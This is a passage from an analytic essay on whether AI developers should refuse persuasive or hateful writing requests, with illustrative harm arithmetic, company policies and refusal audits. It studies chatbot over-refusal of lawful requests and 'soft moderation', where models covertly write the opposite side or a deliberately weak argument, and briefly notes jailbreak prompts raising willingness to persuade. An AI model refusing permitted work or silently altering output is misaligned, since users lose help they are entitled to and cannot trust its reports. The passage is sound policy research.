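People can also suffer from a text they never see, because it changes how others treat them. If an article gives its sympathisers enough cover to post calls for deportation, immigrants among their followers will see the posts without ever having heard of the article. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that more open hostility might lead to more hate crime, but they offer this as a possibility and their experiments didn't measure it. (The claim that a text calling a minority inferior wrongs its members even if nobody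 reads it is a moral one, and no experiment could settle it.)

AI's writing skill probably matters less for frightening people than for giving writers social cover. Better writing helps a reason look respectable, but a crude, misspelt leaflet can frighten a family as much as an elegant one, and perhaps more. AI could make things worse by producing more material and targeting it more precisely. Someone with a grudge and a list of addresses could ask for a different letter to each household, naming the family and the children's school.

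## Estimating the harm added by one more argument

Putting a number on each step between an AI-written argument and a lasting change of mind, and multiplying the numbers, gives the expected number of lasting converts per request:

lasting converts = chance that someone uses the text on others × readers × share of readers who change sides × persistence × share that would not have happened anyway

A lasting convert is someone who moves from one side of a question to the other and is still there about a month later. The inputs in this example are illustrative. Suppose three in ten requesters use the text on other people, and each of those texts has 200 readers. Of the readers, 2% change sides, and 40% of those keep the new view. A fifth of these conversions would not have happened without the AI (call this the added share). Then

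0.3 × 200 × 0.02 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.096

or about one lasting convert for every ten requests.

This figure counts the people persuaded, and those persuaded by the student's brief count equally with those persuaded by the pamphlet. It doesn't measure harm.

### Which inputs have evidence behind them

The 40% figure for persistence has the best support. It matches the British conversation experiments after one month and the tuition question in the 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues. It would be too high over five to ten months, since only about 15% of the AI's effect in the contest with human experts lasted that long.

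The evidence on what share of people change sides is decent for those who pay attention but poor for everyone else. One exclusionary message in a survey moves up to about 5 people in a hundred. If the effect shrinks outside the survey as much as the median expert consulted by Chen and colleagues expected, that falls to 0.7 in a hundred, though the experts were guessing about YouTube advertisements, not essays. The 2% figure lies in between and is more plausible for 200 people who read the text to the end than for 200 who scroll past it.

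The other inputs are guesses. Plenty of AI-written text reaches other people. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025), close to half of 647 survey participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But that figure counts people rather than requests, and it covers any message, from a birthday greeting to an essay against refugees. The number of readers varies too much for any single figure to be typical. None of the experiments measures the added share. An AI company could learn something about it by refusing a random half of its borderline requests and asking the requesters what they did next, although those who planned to distribute hateful material might not answer.

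The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Low value | Converts per request | High value | Converts per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of use on others | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Readers | 10 | 0.005 | 50,000 | 24 |
| Share who change sides | 0.007 | 0.034 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Persistence | 0.15 | 0.036 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Added share | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.8 | 0.38 |

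A million requests produce about five converts if every input is at its low value, and a single request produces 684 if every input is at its high value. Neither combination is likely, but a range this wide means the estimate of 0.096 is very uncertain. Knowing who has an audience, and who could have made the argument without the AI, would narrow the range most, while a more precise estimate of persistence would hardly narrow it.

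### From one request to a million

At 0.096 lasting converts per request, a million requests would produce 96,000. An AI company can't know what will come of each request, so it sets one rule for all requests of a kind. The total therefore matters more than the figure for any one request, and a rule that allows them all may change many people's views even if one more op-ed changes almost nothing.

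Whether 96,000 converts is a lot depends on the view they adopt. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, and in Gallup's surveys the share who wanted less immigration fell by 26 percentage points between 2024 and 2026. That is about 68 million people, or 700 times the number of converts. On a policy debated nationwide, the effect of these AI-written essays would be tiny compared with ordinary swings in opinion. But 96,000 more people who regard a small minority as subhuman would be serious, especially if they lived near its members.

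Simple multiplication probably overstates the total. A million requests with these inputs imply 60 million readings, but many of those would be by the same people, and someone who has already changed sides can't be won over again. Readers also have limited time, so an AI-written essay will often replace another essay that makes the same case. But if repeated exposure to hate speech dulls people to it, as the Polish research suggests, a million hostile texts could do more than a million times the damage of one.

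### A few users with most of the readers

An average of 200 readers per text can hide enormous differences. Suppose that, of a thousand texts people go on to use, 999 reach 20 readers each and one, by a newspaper columnist, reaches 180,000. The average is still 200, but the columnist accounts for 288 of the 320 lasting converts. A refusal that stopped everyone except the columnist would prevent a tenth of the conversions.

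However, a columnist is a capable writer and would probably have produced much the same op-ed without the AI, an hour or two later. If the columnist's added share is 2% instead of 20%, the 288 converts become 29, and the total for all thousand texts drops from 320 to 61. Multiplying average reach by the average added share therefore overstated the total about fivefold, because the people with the most readers tended to need the least help. The users to worry about are the exceptions, such as someone who runs several popular accounts, writes badly and wants a hundred posts a week.

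### The price of attention

Chen and colleagues (2025) estimate persuasion at scale more carefully. They draw on the political scientist John Zaller's point that a voter has to receive a message before accepting it. Experiments pay people to receive the message and measure only whether they accept it. Chen and colleagues therefore bought real advertisements to find out what it costs to get someone to talk to a political chatbot, then divided that cost by the effect they had measured after five weeks.

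| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect (percentage points) | Cost per persuaded voter | Votes within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | 5 | $74 | not estimated |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 | $53 | 57,000 |
| Chatbot, through the paid survey site Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 | 5,500 |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 | 21,000 in a month |

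Running the AI model cost about five cents of the $3.68, and the rest paid for people's attention. Even if the argument were free, a campaign would therefore save almost nothing. The same is true for a pamphleteer, who would still have to pay a printer and hand out the pamphlets.

The comparison with advertising is much shakier than the finding about attention. Chen and colleagues assumed that 1% of the advertisement's survey effect would survive in real life, the lowest guess any of their experts gave, but that all of the chatbot's effect would. They acknowledge that this could favor the chatbot, since the people who came through Meta were less engaged than the paid participants. With the experts' median guess of 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, adds that people may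 trust a chatbot more inside a scientific study than outside one. They would presumably trust a chatbot with a campaign's name on it even less.

Newer models increase acceptance but do little to increase reception. In 2025, the chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, newer models were more persuasive than advertisements on tuition for undocumented immigrants and on the minimum wage, where they moved opposition by 13.6 percentage points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement. That paper gives no new cost per voter, but if the same fraction of the newer models' effect on tuition lasted, the $74 would fall to roughly $47. When the models argued against the tuition benefit, they moved its supporters by less than 7 points on average, and the same calculation gives about $145.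 Both figures assume that no more people click on the advertisement than before, because people decide whether to click before they see the argument.

### A campaign with its own chatbot

The campaign group that wants to argue with strangers needs different inputs, again illustrative. The group will certainly use the chatbot. It pays for 10,000 conversations, in which 7% of people change sides and 40% of those keep the new view. Half of the conversions would not have happened otherwise:

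1 × 10,000 × 0.07 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 140

One campaign would therefore add as many lasting converts as about 1,460 ordinary requests, and at $3.68 per conversation it would cost $36,800. The 7% comes from the tuition experiment, so it applies to a common policy position, not to contempt for a minority. Even for the policy it is probably too high, because everyone in that half of the experiment started out on the other side, whereas many people who click on a campaign's advertisement already agree with it.

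The group can't scale this up without limit. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing their paid invitation to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations. With the inputs above, those conversations would add 15,400 converts for roughly $4 million. A university placed that invitation, and people respond more readily to universities than to most other sponsors.

A refusal might also prevent fewer than half of the conversions, because the group could spend its $36,800 on YouTube advertisements instead. At $100 per persuaded voter, it would win over 368 people, more than the 280 it could expect from the chatbot. That price comes from an advertisement in favour of immigrants, and one against them might do worse. But the added share for a campaign with money could be close to zero, or even negative if the refusal pushed the group toward a method that works better.

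### Could the requester have got it elsewhere?

The student could find nearly all of the case for lower immigration without the AI, since think tanks, newspapers and debating clubs have published it many times. The AI saves an afternoon of reading. AI authorship also doesn't seem to make a written argument much more persuasive, at least with older models. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, messages written by ordinary people were about as persuasive as those written by GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Tadepalli cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies that also found AI and human persuaders about equal on average. The AI adds no converts if the person would have written an equally good text unaided, but it accounts for all of the text's converts if the person would otherwise have given up.

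Hostile writing about large, familiar minorities is also easy to find. The pamphleteer may have more trouble if the target is a small sect with one meeting hall, about which nobody has written anything. Someone who wants a different letter for each household can't copy those from a website either. In such cases the AI supplies text that didn't exist, and the share of the harm it adds could be high.

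Open-weight models are the other main alternative. Anyone can download one and run it privately, where its developer cannot refuse requests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had various models try to persuade a simulated voter to take a randomly chosen side. Nearly all of them succeeded more than half the time. The best performers included DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models with only 32 billion parameters, alongside Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The voter was itself an AI model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which may accept arguments that a person would reject. There is also some evidence from real people. The assistant that Velez and colleagues built ran partly on DeepSeek V3.2, another open-weight model, and it shifted participants' views of social media when the researchers paid them to discuss the subject.

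Using such a model takes a little skill or money, so some people who are refused will not bother. They are probably the least committed requesters, who would also have done the least with the text. A refusal could therefore stop a large share of requests but a much smaller share of the harm.

The added share also depends on who is deciding. Suppose three companies' chatbots would each write the pamphlet. If any one company refuses, the pamphleteer goes to another, so that refusal alone prevents nothing, but if all three refused, the pamphleteer might give up. "They could get it elsewhere" is therefore a much better reason for a single company to fulfill the request than for an industry or a legislature to allow it, though open-weight models limit what even an industry-wide refusal or a law could prevent.

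### Supply and demand

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, go further and argue that the supply of false information hardly matters. More of it would increase consumption only if it were scarce or if people wanted more than they could find, and they think neither is true. False stories are free and plentiful, and most go unread. The average internet user sees very few, while a small, vocal group seeks them out because of strong partisanship or distrust of institutions. Conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that demand explains the difference.

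They also point out that AI helps reliable publishers as well as liars. Because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable content before the harm outweighed the benefit. For example, if better tools made good journalism 1% more appealing, falsehoods would need to become 20% to 100% more appealing to offset that gain.

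The same conclusion holds for the student's brief, but for a different reason. Most people have already seen many arguments for lower immigration in ordinary newspapers, so one more adds little.

The argument fits the pamphlet less well. Demand explains what people look for, but the residents of the street received the pamphlet without looking for it. A healthy balance of content across the country also does little for a family whose neighbours have all received the same pamphlet. And Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that they relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media, so they can't rule out worse effects elsewhere.

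After the 2024 elections, two of those researchers, Simon and Altay (2025), concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the predicted wave of AI manipulation had not arrived. They attribute this to the general difficulty of mass persuasion. The 2024 American election cycle cost more than $15 billion. Yet when researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. Commercial advertising isn't much more powerful. A 1% increase in spending typically raises sales by about 0.1%.

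Part of the 2023 argument is now outdated. Simon, Altay and Mercier called it unproven that AI could write more persuasive content, but Simon no longer disputes that it can. The argument now rests only on the difficulty of getting people's attention, which makes it narrower but still strong. Researchers who found large effects acknowledge this difficulty. AIhub reports that David Rand, who worked on the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, sees getting people to engage with a chatbot as a high bar.

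The best reply is that chatbots are acquiring an audience of their own. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, note that people increasingly use them in place of search engines. Whoever controls a popular chatbot doesn't need to buy attention at $3.68 a time. But the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that having an audience isn't enough, since the assistant mentioned basic income to each user in only two or three conversations on average. Without the news story and suggested topics that the researchers added, it would have needed an estimated 11 more weeks to reach as many people. A chatbot's existing audience also doesn't help the four requesters, who don't control a chatbot that people already use.

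### What the multiplication leaves out

Social cover doesn't appear in the formula, because it affects people who already hold the view.

The formula also omits the requester, who is the only reader of a text that never leaves the chat. Counting the requester as one more reader would correct this, provided the share who change sides is set higher for people who are undecided and reading closely.

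The formula also counts converts in only one direction, although the same AI systems write for the other side. In the tuition experiment, the arguments for the benefit moved people much further than the arguments against it. If equal numbers of people asked for each kind and found similar audiences, the AI would on balance make the public more generous to immigrants. The net change is the fairer figure for a disputed policy, but it makes less sense for the pamphlet, because a neighbour who comes to admire a family can't undo the misery caused by one who learns to despise it.

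Finally, a changed attitude does not necessarily lead to a harmful act. Simon and Altay cite many studies in which fact-checks corrected false beliefs but had a negligible effect on voting intentions. On the other hand, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found the AI nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children. But giving to a children's charity is quick and earns approval, so the result may not generalize well to acts that most people would be ashamed of.

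This last step could change the total greatly. If one in 10,000 lasting converts went on to harass or attack somebody, the 96,000 converts from a million requests would commit about ten such acts. If one in 100 did, they would commit 960. No experiment shows which rate is closer to the truth. Neither figure would include an attack by a reader who already hated the minority and took the pamphlet as encouragement, since that reader was never a convert.

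## What AI developers refuse and what refusal costs

AI companies write their rules for whole kinds of request and train their models to follow them.

OpenAI publishes its rules in unusual detail. Its *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the models behind ChatGPT should behave and gives examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI has announced two updates since the October 2025 version, and its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rules on persuasion or hateful content in either.

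### The four requests under OpenAI's rules

Under OpenAI's guidelines, a student who asks for a debate brief should get one. OpenAI wants its models to give balanced answers by default but to argue for almost any position when a user asks. In one example, a user asks for the case that Stalin was a good leader, and the model should write it, starting with industrialisation, while noting that the regime killed millions. OpenAI reasons that refusing to discuss a divisive topic takes a side because it favours the status quo. The student doesn't have to prove that there is a debate, since the model should assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous.

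The columnist should also get the op-ed against refugees if it is for a broad audience, such as a national newspaper's readers, because OpenAI's rule forbids political content designed to manipulate particular people or demographic groups, such as a letter to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans. A leaflet that plays on the fears of pensioners in one town would break the rule. The rule doesn't closely match what experiments have found persuasive. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalising the argument added little, while filling it with facts, which OpenAI permits, worked best. But those experiments tested the use of personal information in general, and a message designed to exploit someone's fears might be more persuasive.

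OpenAI prohibits the pamphlet. Its models must not demean or dehumanise people because of their religion, race or similar characteristics, and no user or business customer can override this rule. OpenAI's closest example is a request to list reasons for putting Christians into camps, which the model should decline before offering to discuss concerns about religion in public life or the history of religious persecution. A pamphlet calling for mass deportation is harder to classify because it targets people by legal status and, in practice, largely by nationality.

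A pamphleteer who already has a draft may get more help. OpenAI lets its models translate, paraphrase or correct text that a user supplies, even if they wouldn't generate it from scratch, and this exception appears to cover hateful material. OpenAI reasons that this adds little harm because the user already has the text and plenty of other tools could correct it. That may be too lenient for a pamphlet, because Röttger and colleagues found that AI-assisted writers seemed friendlier and better educated. A paraphrase could therefore make the pamphlet look more respectable without adding any claims.

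The campaign group's chatbot is the hardest of the four to classify. OpenAI generally lets businesses give a chatbot a viewpoint, and one of its examples is a chatbot that argues against affirmative action. However, its usage policies prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as large-scale messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The group therefore couldn't use its chatbot to campaign in a referendum on refugee quotas. If no vote is planned, arguing for lower immigration seems to fall outside that definition, though it might still count as lobbying.

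The rule against targeting particular people creates another difficulty for the group. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should offer general arguments and relevant facts but not persuasion tailored to him. Otherwise, a campaigner could get around the rule by posing as the voter they wanted to manipulate. A chatbot that answers each stranger's objections will inevitably adapt to that person somewhat, and it isn't clear how much of this OpenAI would accept. The model often can't tell who will see its answers, so OpenAI also relies on acting against the accounts of people who misuse them.

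### Anthropic, Google and xAI

*Freedom of Expression in Generative AI Models* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules of eight AI companies as of mid-2025. Companies revise these rules often, so some details will have changed.

Anthropic prohibited users from promoting discriminatory practices based on race, religion, nationality or "any other identifying trait". That rules out the pamphlet. Read literally, it would also rule out the student's brief, because most immigration laws treat people differently by nationality. Anthropic evidently doesn't intend this, since its models have argued against tuition benefits for undocumented immigrants. Anthropic also prohibited conspiratorial narratives aimed at a group, which would cover a claim that a minority secretly runs the banks. In its January 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks its model Claude to be willing to make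 the strongest case for positions Claude doesn't hold, which supports writing the brief and the op-ed.

Google told users not to engage in hatred or hate speech but did not name the groups it meant to protect. It allowed exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes, or where the public benefit substantially outweighed the harm. The pamphlet would break the rule, though a teacher who wanted something similar for a lesson on propaganda might qualify for an exception.

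xAI, which makes Grok, was the only one of the eight without a rule on hate speech. Nothing in its terms specifically prohibited the pamphlet. It did tell users not to mislead people about the nature and source of the AI's output, so the campaign group couldn't have passed its chatbot off as a human volunteer.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that none of the companies with a hate speech rule clearly explained what harm the rule was meant to prevent. This makes the rules hard to assess. A ban meant to stop readers from adopting a view should depend partly on evidence about persuasion, but that evidence matters much less if the ban is meant to protect people from intimidation or insult.

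### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Some companies also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI instead addresses persuasion through its Model Spec, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a category for harmful manipulation to its framework that September. The category covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. That threshold is far above anything a single op-ed could do, though a network of persuasive chatbots might reach it.

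### What chatbots do when people ask

Models don't always follow their developers' written rules. In tests described on its alignment blog, OpenAI found that GPT-4o followed the Model Spec 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Those figures cover everything from tone to safety, so they don't measure how often the models mishandle political requests.

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, has tested this more directly. Its first audit, in February 2024, found that most chatbots refused more than 40% of requests for controversial but lawful content. They also often helped one side of an argument and not the other, though the evidence for this was anecdotal. For example, chatbots would not write a Facebook post against letting transgender women compete in women's sport. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, reprinted the findings in *Freedom of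 Expression in Generative AI*.

For the 2025 audit, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave each of eight models 64 requests on subjects such as systemic racism, transgender athletes and the war in Ukraine. 24 were for the arguments behind a position, and 40 were for a Facebook post promoting one. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if it contradicted the request, but not if it fulfilled the request and added counterarguments. The table shows the share of requests that each model fulfilled.

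| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All requests | All requests in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 93% | 95% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 79% | 80% | 80% | not tested |
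| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | not tested |

(The 2024 figures are for earlier models from the same companies and a smaller set of requests.)

The American and French models wrote every argument, so by late 2025 the student would probably have got the brief from any of them. The columnist was less certain to get the op-ed, because an op-ed, like a Facebook post, is meant to win over the public. A model's caution about posts achieves little if it will supply the arguments, since a user can paste them into Facebook. The audit covered only subjects of current public debate, so it provides almost no evidence about how the models would treat the pamphlet.

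Small differences in the table mean little because each model received each request only once and, with 40 posts, the margin of error is about 15 points either way. Chance could explain why Claude appears more reluctant than GPT-5, but the gap between Claude and Grok is too large for that.

*Measuring Free Expression in Generative AI Tools* (Greene and Shapiro, 2025) used a less selective method. The researchers had AI models turn news headlines into opinion questions, then asked a GPT model and DeepSeek to answer each question both "yes" and "no" and to write social media posts for both answers. Neither model refused any request. But when asked for posts answering "no", each model wrote posts answering "yes" 22% of the time. When asked for posts answering "yes", the GPT model wrote posts answering "no" 11% of the time and DeepSeek did so 13% of the time.

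These results are compatible with the other audit because the methods differed. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues chose especially contentious topics and counted a contradictory answer as a refusal, whereas Greene and Shapiro counted the two separately. The greater trouble with arguing "no" isn't necessarily a sign of political bias, because a question drawn from a headline may propose something popular, which would make "no" harder to defend. GPT was particularly unwilling to write posts against free speech.

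In conversations, the models complied almost every time. They accepted every persuasion task in the first tuition and minimum wage experiment of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, and all but one in the second. Claude Sonnet 4, which was in the first experiment, had refused or contradicted 42% of the Facebook requests in the audit. The difference may arise because tuition is less controversial than many of the audit's subjects. Still, it is odd for a model to be more willing to persuade someone in conversation than to write a post, since conversation is usually more persuasive. A post can reach more people, though, which is some reason for caution.

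Models differ more in their willingness to argue for a claim when it is false. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 mostly declined, while other leading models were willing. Matthew Kowal and colleagues found similar willingness in 2025 with the Attempt to Persuade Eval, a benchmark that records whether a model tries to persuade a simulated user, whether or not it succeeds. Many models often tried even on plainly harmful topics, such as joining a terrorist group. Prompts designed to defeat their safety training made some of them more willing.

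All these results go out of date quickly. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built AI Watchman, a system that tracks refusals on more than 400 social issues, and found signs of changes in company policy in the models' answers. When asked to repeat what Wikipedia says about Taiwan, DeepSeek responded differently in April 2025 than in February.

### Who pays for a refusal

A student whose request is refused loses only an afternoon to reading, but the total can still be large. If a million students each lose three hours, refusals waste three million hours of their work by withholding arguments that anyone can look up.

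Some people need hostile material for a good reason and can't easily get it elsewhere. A moderator may want several hundred new insults against a small sect to test whether a filter catches them. Teachers and researchers have similar needs, and experiments on AI-written hostility would be difficult to run with a model that won't write any. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that no company clearly exempted particular users, such as journalists, from its hate speech rules. OpenAI's models may quote a 1930s leaflet calling Jews parasites if they explain why such language is dehumanising, which would suit the teacher better than the moderator. The audits counted refused requests, not users, so it is unknown how many moderators or teachers are refused.

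Refusal can also hurt the minorities it is supposed to protect. In the 2025 audit, only DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused requests for arguments, and every refusal concerned a subject sensitive in China, including the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. These models could have refused to help someone argue on the Uyghurs' behalf, under rules that serve the government accused of mistreating them.

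Western models show a milder form of this problem. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) tested models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Board, a panel of experts that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked the models for flyers and poems criticising governments and their leaders. On average, they refused 34% of requests about places that restrict such criticism, compared with 14% for places that permit it. The Board doesn't claim that the companies intended this difference.

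In democracies, people worry more about unequal treatment of left and right. A model that argued for more immigration but not for less would help only one side of a debate. The main figures from the 2025 audit don't separate requests by political side, so they can't show whether the imbalance reported in 2024 has gone. But people can suspect bias on very little evidence. In 2023, critics accused OpenAI of left-wing bias after a report that ChatGPT would write a poem praising Joe Biden but not one praising Donald Trump. Such episodes probably reduce trust in the company among people who already suspect it, but none of the audits measured trust.

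There is also little evidence on how many people switch to another AI after a refusal. They could easily find one that complies, since Grok fulfilled all 64 requests in the audit and Llama 4, which people can download and run themselves, fulfilled 95%. OpenAI expects businesses that impose overly strict rules on their users to lose out in an open market. That is only a prediction, but AI companies have acted as if they believe it. Google's models, for example, went from fulfilling fewer than half of the requests to 91% in about a year and a half.

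If the people who switch to a less careful model are mainly students and columnists, the cautious company loses customers without benefiting the public. If a pamphleteer switches, that could make matters slightly worse, because the less careful model will write the pamphlet without offering the accurate information about the minority that a careful model might have provided.

### Partial answers

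Developers increasingly try to avoid flat refusals. In September 2025, OpenAI changed the refusal style in the Model Spec to "safe completion", in which the model helps as far as it safely can and is open about what it leaves out. If a user wants a letter that exploits a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, the model should decline to target the neighbour but offer a persuasive letter for a general reader. If a user wants a flatmate advertisement that excludes white people, the model should write it without the exclusion.

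The model could handle the pamphlet similarly. If the author's real complaint is that the minority's leaders have misused public money or that its religious schools teach too little science, the model could write a pamphlet that makes that complaint with evidence and leaves out the claim that members of the group are inferior. This would give an author with a genuine grievance most of what they need, though it wouldn't satisfy one who only wants to call people inferior.

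For the brief and the op-ed, the mildest option is to write the full argument and label it as one-sided, perhaps with the best objections underneath. This could help a student who is still making up their mind. It doesn't protect the op-ed's readers, because the columnist can delete the label before submitting the article. Even a label that people see may have little effect, because warnings failed to protect users of the biased writing assistants that Williams-Ceci, Naaman and their colleagues tested.

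A requirement to use only true claims is harder to remove, because it changes the argument itself. It would weaken a conspiracy theory about a minority far more than the case for lower immigration. Most people would want a restriction to work roughly this way.

A partial answer is worst when the user doesn't notice that it is partial. Greene and Shapiro use the term "soft moderation" for cases where a model alters what it writes without openly refusing. Some of the posts they requested, for example, argued the opposite of what they had asked for. A user in a hurry might publish such a post. OpenAI's rules say that a model that can't follow an instruction should make that clear, and most people would rather be refused openly than be given something different without being told.

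A deliberately weak argument would be even harder to detect. The columnist might get an op-ed against refugees that takes the requested side but leaves out its best points, and both audits would count that as compliance. To catch it, auditors would have to request matching arguments for and against the same policy and test how well each persuades real readers.

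## Setting refusal policy by evidence or by precaution

A company deciding whether its AI should refuse a kind of request can weigh the harm that refusing prevents against the help it withholds. Let m be the share of requests from people who would misuse the text, h the marginal harm of each misuse, and b the benefit that each legitimate user loses. The company should refuse when

m × h > (1 − m) × b

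Both sides have to be measured in the same unit. The examples below use hours of a person's time, which is crude but easy to follow. Their inputs are again illustrative.

### The brief and the pamphlet under this rule

Refusing the student's brief costs the student three hours of reading. Suppose one in twenty people who ask for such a brief are not students and will post it online under several false names. With the earlier inputs for readers, persuasion, persistence and added share, each misuse produces 0.32 lasting converts. If v is the harm done by one convert, the two sides balance when

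0.05 × 0.32 × v = 0.95 × 3

which makes v about 178 hours. The company should therefore refuse only if moving one person toward lower immigration does as much harm as wasting more than four working weeks. People who want lower immigration would call that change a benefit, so for them v is negative. The value of v decides this case, and no study of persuasion can supply it. A company that doesn't want to take a side on immigration has no grounds for setting v that high, and should write the brief.

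Suppose nine in ten people who request the pamphlet want to distribute it, and the tenth is a teacher or moderator who has ten hours of extra work if the AI refuses. Each pamphlet reaches five families from the minority, and each family loses ten hours to worry, for a total of 50 hours of harm. If a fifth of refused pamphleteers give up, the marginal harm is 50 ÷ 5 = 10 hours. The left side of the rule is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the right side is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the company should refuse even if the pamphlet persuades nobody. These figures probably understate the case for refusing, because an hour of fear is worse than an hour of extra work.

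In this case, refusal is worthwhile only if at least about one in 45 pamphleteers give up when refused. The share could easily be lower for a company whose rivals would all write the pamphlet.

Models also misjudge requests, so a rule against pamphlets can do more harm than good if a model applies it even slightly too broadly. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 leading models in which the safer ones also tended to refuse more harmless requests. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 means the rankings match exactly. In the pamphlet example, refusing 100 requests saves 800 hours on balance, and wrongly refusing 267 students would cancel that saving. If 100,000 people ask for ordinary arguments about immigration for every 100 who ask for the pamphlet, an error rate of 0.27% would be enough to cancel it.

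### Precaution at its strongest

Nobody has measured the added share, or how often contempt leads to violence. Precautionary reasoning supports restricting an activity that might do serious harm before anyone knows how large or likely the harm is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. Regulators disregarded the danger while scientists lacked proof that asbestos caused lung disease, and the proof often came too late.

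The precautionary principle began in environmental policy. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes its spread to public health and dangerous technologies, but according to *Accountability of Generative AI* (2025), there is no agreement on how far it should apply to generative AI. It is relevant to speech mainly when cause and effect are in doubt. Schauer points out in *Is it Better to Be Safe than Sorry?* that nobody doubts a cross burning beside a Black person's home causes fear. It is much harder to establish whether advocating terrorism leads to more terrorism.

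The simplest precautionary rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It is too cautious as a general rule. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6, depending on luck, and another yields 15 or 5. Under maximin, we would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. An AI company that followed this rule would refuse even the student's brief, because some reader might conceivably turn violent.

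The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed a "core" precautionary principle in 2006, which limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- The decision-maker cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The riskier options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- Those outcomes are realistic. Hopster, who also defends a version of the principle, finds that all scholars of precaution seem to agree on this condition.

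Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The pamphlet fits the conditions fairly well. The earlier estimates of attacks by new converts ranged from ten to 960 per million requests, and no experiment can narrow that range. Society gains almost nothing from another pamphlet calling a minority inferior. An attack on a family is unacceptable, and the history of propaganda makes it realistic, at least where a violent movement already exists. The brief clearly fails the second condition, because people in a democracy have much to gain from arguing about immigration. It probably also fails the fourth.

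Two features of AI persuasion strengthen the case for caution. First, models change quickly, so a company that waits for published studies will usually be setting rules for one model with evidence about an earlier one. Second, the people at risk gain nothing. Simon Caney, a political philosopher, makes this argument about climate change, where the benefits of taking the risk go almost entirely to those who impose it on others. Here the pamphleteer gets a pamphlet and the company gets a subscriber, while the family bears the risk. The evidence-based rule adds up everyone's hours as though they all belonged to one person, so it doesn't account for this unfairness.

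Some versions of precaution also shift the burden of proof to whoever wants to carry on the activity. A company that is allowed to sell persuasive chatbots until critics prove harm is better off not looking for any. If it first had to show, to some reasonable standard, that the chatbots were safe, it would have a reason to run the studies, for which it already has the data.

The reason for caution also matters. If a company is cautious only because it doesn't know the probabilities, every good study weakens its case for refusing. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues instead that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. On that view, a company could learn exactly how rarely pamphlets lead to attacks and still reasonably refuse to write the pamphlets.

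### Refusal has risks too

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that the strong form of the principle is "literally paralyzing". Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a principle that forbids risky options forbids all of them. The objection applies well to AI refusals, which carry risks of their own. They can also turn away people defending a persecuted minority, or send someone writing an exclusionary pamphlet to a model with weaker safeguards. People who think AI companies suppress their side of the immigration debate may become more hostile to the other side.

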